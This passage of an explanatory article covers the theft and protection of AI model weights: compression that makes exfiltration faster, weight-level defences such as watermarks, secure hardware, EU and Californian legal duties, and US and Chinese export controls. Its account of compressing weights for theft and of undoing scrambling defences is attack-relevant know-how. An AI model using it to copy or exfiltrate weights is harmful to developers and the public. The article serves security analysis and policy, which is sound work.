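Nearly all the knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights, because when the researchers gave random weights the same training, the smaller model scored 25.6%, about the level of guessing. The retraining also took little data, since 1 billion tokens is about 0.014% of the 7 trillion that Alibaba used to pretrain the model.

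Brown and colleagues describe the result at 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression without a loss of performance, which slightly overstates both the compression and the performance. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold compression. The test score fell by only 1.6 points, but the loss on web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from about 27 to 40, so the copy was noticeably worse at predicting text.

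The larger model held up less well, losing 22 points at an 11-fold reduction. At lower compression, the new method did no better than AQLM or only slightly better. The larger model received only a twentieth as much retraining, which may explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't show that it would have recovered with more.

For very large models, the evidence is indirect. Brown and colleagues compressed Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per weight and measured how much the restored weights differed from the originals. The average error was small, so they suggest that a 160-fold reduction might be possible, but they did not have the resources to test how well the compressed model worked.

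The average error is a poor substitute for such a test because equally large changes can do very different amounts of harm, as the two-weight network and Llama-7B's super weight showed. A small error spread over 70 billion weights could be harmless or disastrous, depending on where it falls. A 14-fold reduction has been shown for one small model, so the 3.5-hour figure in the table of copying times is speculative. But defenders can't safely rule out similar compression of large models, and a thief may accept a copy somewhat worse than the original.

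### Defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress. They trained a small Qwen model with a penalty on similarities between the rows of each matrix, since unrelated rows look more like random numbers. Storing the model with the same accuracy then took only 3% to 10% more space. That would add between one and four hours to a theft that otherwise takes 1.4 days to transfer the weights.

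A more inventive defence uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. The developer regularly changes a model's query and key matrices in ways that cancel out, so the model's output stays the same, but a piece of the file copied before a change no longer fits a piece copied after it. However, someone who knows about the cancellation can look for properties that the changes leave intact. Brown and colleagues got a single layer working again with little effort, although reconstructing a whole model was much harder. The method might delay a thief but shouldn't be the main protection.

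They consider forensic watermarks the most promising of the three. A forensic watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a particular copy. If a stolen file turns up, the watermark can show which data centre the file came from and when, but it can't prevent the theft.

The pattern consists of tiny changes to many weights, and only the owner knows which weights changed and in which direction. Suppose the owner stores one bit in 10,000 weights whose typical size is 1 by moving each up or down by 0.06. To read the bit, the owner adds up the 10,000 weights, reversing the sign of those it moved down. The changes then add up to 10,000 × 0.06 = 600. The original values have random signs and largely cancel, leaving a total of around √10,000 = 100. The signal is about six times the noise, although each change is far too small to stand out.

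In the experiment, the watermark held 128 bits, and computing it for one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, the owner could still recover all 128 bits. A cryptographic signature wouldn't survive fine-tuning, because changing a single weight invalidates it.

The researchers did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the watermark. They also fine-tuned very lightly, using less than 1/800 of the tokens needed to restore their compressed copy of Qwen2-1.5B. It is therefore uncertain whether a watermark would survive the kind of theft the paper describes. If a thief runs the model privately, the owner never gets a file to examine.

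### Hardware that keeps the weights inside

Encryption on disk doesn't protect weights while a model is running, because an ordinary chip has to decrypt them before using them. In confidential computing, the chip decrypts them only within a protected area that the machine's administrators can't read. Before releasing the decryption key, the developer's system checks that the chip is genuine and runs approved software.

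A tamper-proof weight module would go further by keeping the weights permanently inside a sealed device. The device would take in prompts and send out text, much as banks already use sealed devices to work with secret keys. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and the sealed module eighth. Neither was among the top six for cost-effectiveness, where a shared collection of security tools and advice came first.

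Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and could profit from some of the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked its reviewers to look for signs of bias. The conflict matters more for the recommendation to define standards for security testing, which Irregular sells, than for the sealed module.

Such hardware would make some research much harder. Nanda and colleagues could explain the addition network only because they could read its matrices and remove parts of them, and Astra's repair of Qwen required changing the weights directly. A developer could keep a less protected copy for research, but then a thief would target that copy. The developer could instead let approved programs study the weights inside the module, which would be safer but slower, since researchers often don't know in advance what they need to look at.

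Customers would get worse service too if the developer couldn't quickly move a model to other machines when demand rose or a module failed. Stricter security also affects staff. For protecting know-how at the highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list shielded buildings, government-style background checks, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect protecting weights to interfere less with productivity, because a company can restrict access to one file without restricting every conversation about it.

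None of this hardware would stop distillation or prevent a customer from misusing the model, since both work through the ordinary text interface.

### Legal duties to protect weights and report thefts

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against cyberattacks. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply. Its signatories agree to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders, and to protect weights they haven't published. The suggested measures include keeping a register of every device that stores the weights and encrypting them in storage. If someone steals weights, a signatory should send the authorities a first report within five days of finding out.

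California's SB 53, a law from September 2025, relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or copying. This requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They can choose their own measures but can be fined if they don't follow their published framework.

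SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft that hadn't hurt anyone could therefore have to report it under the European code but not under this part of the Californian law. This is a serious gap, because a report of theft is most useful before anyone has used the model to cause harm.

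Neither approach specifies a level of security as precisely as RAND's framework does. RAND studied how governments enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries and found that successful systems combine clear requirements with a capable institution, checks on compliance and penalties. RAND's levels could supply the requirements for AI companies, but governments would still need inspectors who can tell whether a company that claims SL3 has reached it.

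### Weights as a controlled export

The United States briefly treated weights as goods that need an export licence. In January 2025, the Commerce Department published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which covered advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. The threshold for weights was 10²⁶ training operations, about 33 times the estimate given earlier for Kimi K2's pretraining. Companies could send such weights to close allies under an exception but needed a licence for most other destinations.

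The rule exempted all published weights, however powerful the model. It also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model, since controlling them would achieve little if anyone could download something better.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners.

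China began considering its own restrictions in October 2026. Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg that a Commerce Ministry draft would ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Language models that the authorities consider "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad. The draft's restrictions depend on what a model can do, unlike the American threshold, which was based on how much computing went into it.

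Chinese developers had already become more cautious by November. Alibaba introduced its newest Qwen model without publishing the full version's weights. Tencent reduced the cyberattack abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the draft, but the companies may have had other reasons too. Withholding weights lets Alibaba charge for access, and the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had recently used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries.

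Developers can limit a model's dangerous abilities before release without an export rule, and people abroad can still use its other abilities. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, recommends leaving material about attacks out of the training data, which he calls a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness. A model that never learned a skill is safer than one that refuses to use it, though someone with the weights could try to add the skill through fine-tuning.

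One argument for export controls on weights is that a country without enough chips to train a leading model may still have enough to run one. If weights could cross borders freely, that country could use a leading model trained elsewhere despite restrictions on chips. Another argument is that a mistaken export would be hard to correct, because the exporter can't recall the file. Requiring a licence also lets the government set conditions, such as SL3 protection at the foreign data centre that will hold the copy.

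Opponents can reply that export rules don't stop theft, because they govern transfers that a developer chooses to make. Most developers of closed models already have strong commercial reasons not to hand over their weights, so the rules mainly affect copies they keep on their own or their partners' servers abroad to give foreign customers a faster and more reliable service. If licences for these copies took too long, those customers might switch to a Chinese open-weight model.

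A fixed computing threshold also goes out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. If that pace has continued, a model that required 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would require about an eighth as many two years later, and a developer could match it without reaching the threshold. Lowering the threshold regularly would help but would subject more and more companies to the rules. A test of capabilities avoids this problem, although officials would have to decide which results make a model dangerous or "world-leading".

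The exemption for open weights is the hardest part of the export rules to defend or to remove. It lets a company publish a model for everyone, even though the company would need a licence to send an equally capable closed model to a well-guarded server in another country. But if the government removed the exemption, it would be restricting publication, which supporters of open weights say would harm research, competition and privacy.

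Export control therefore seems most useful for ensuring that copies of the most capable closed models go only to places that can protect them. It does little to protect the original file at home. A developer in California with weak security could comply fully with an export rule and still lose its weights to an intruder.
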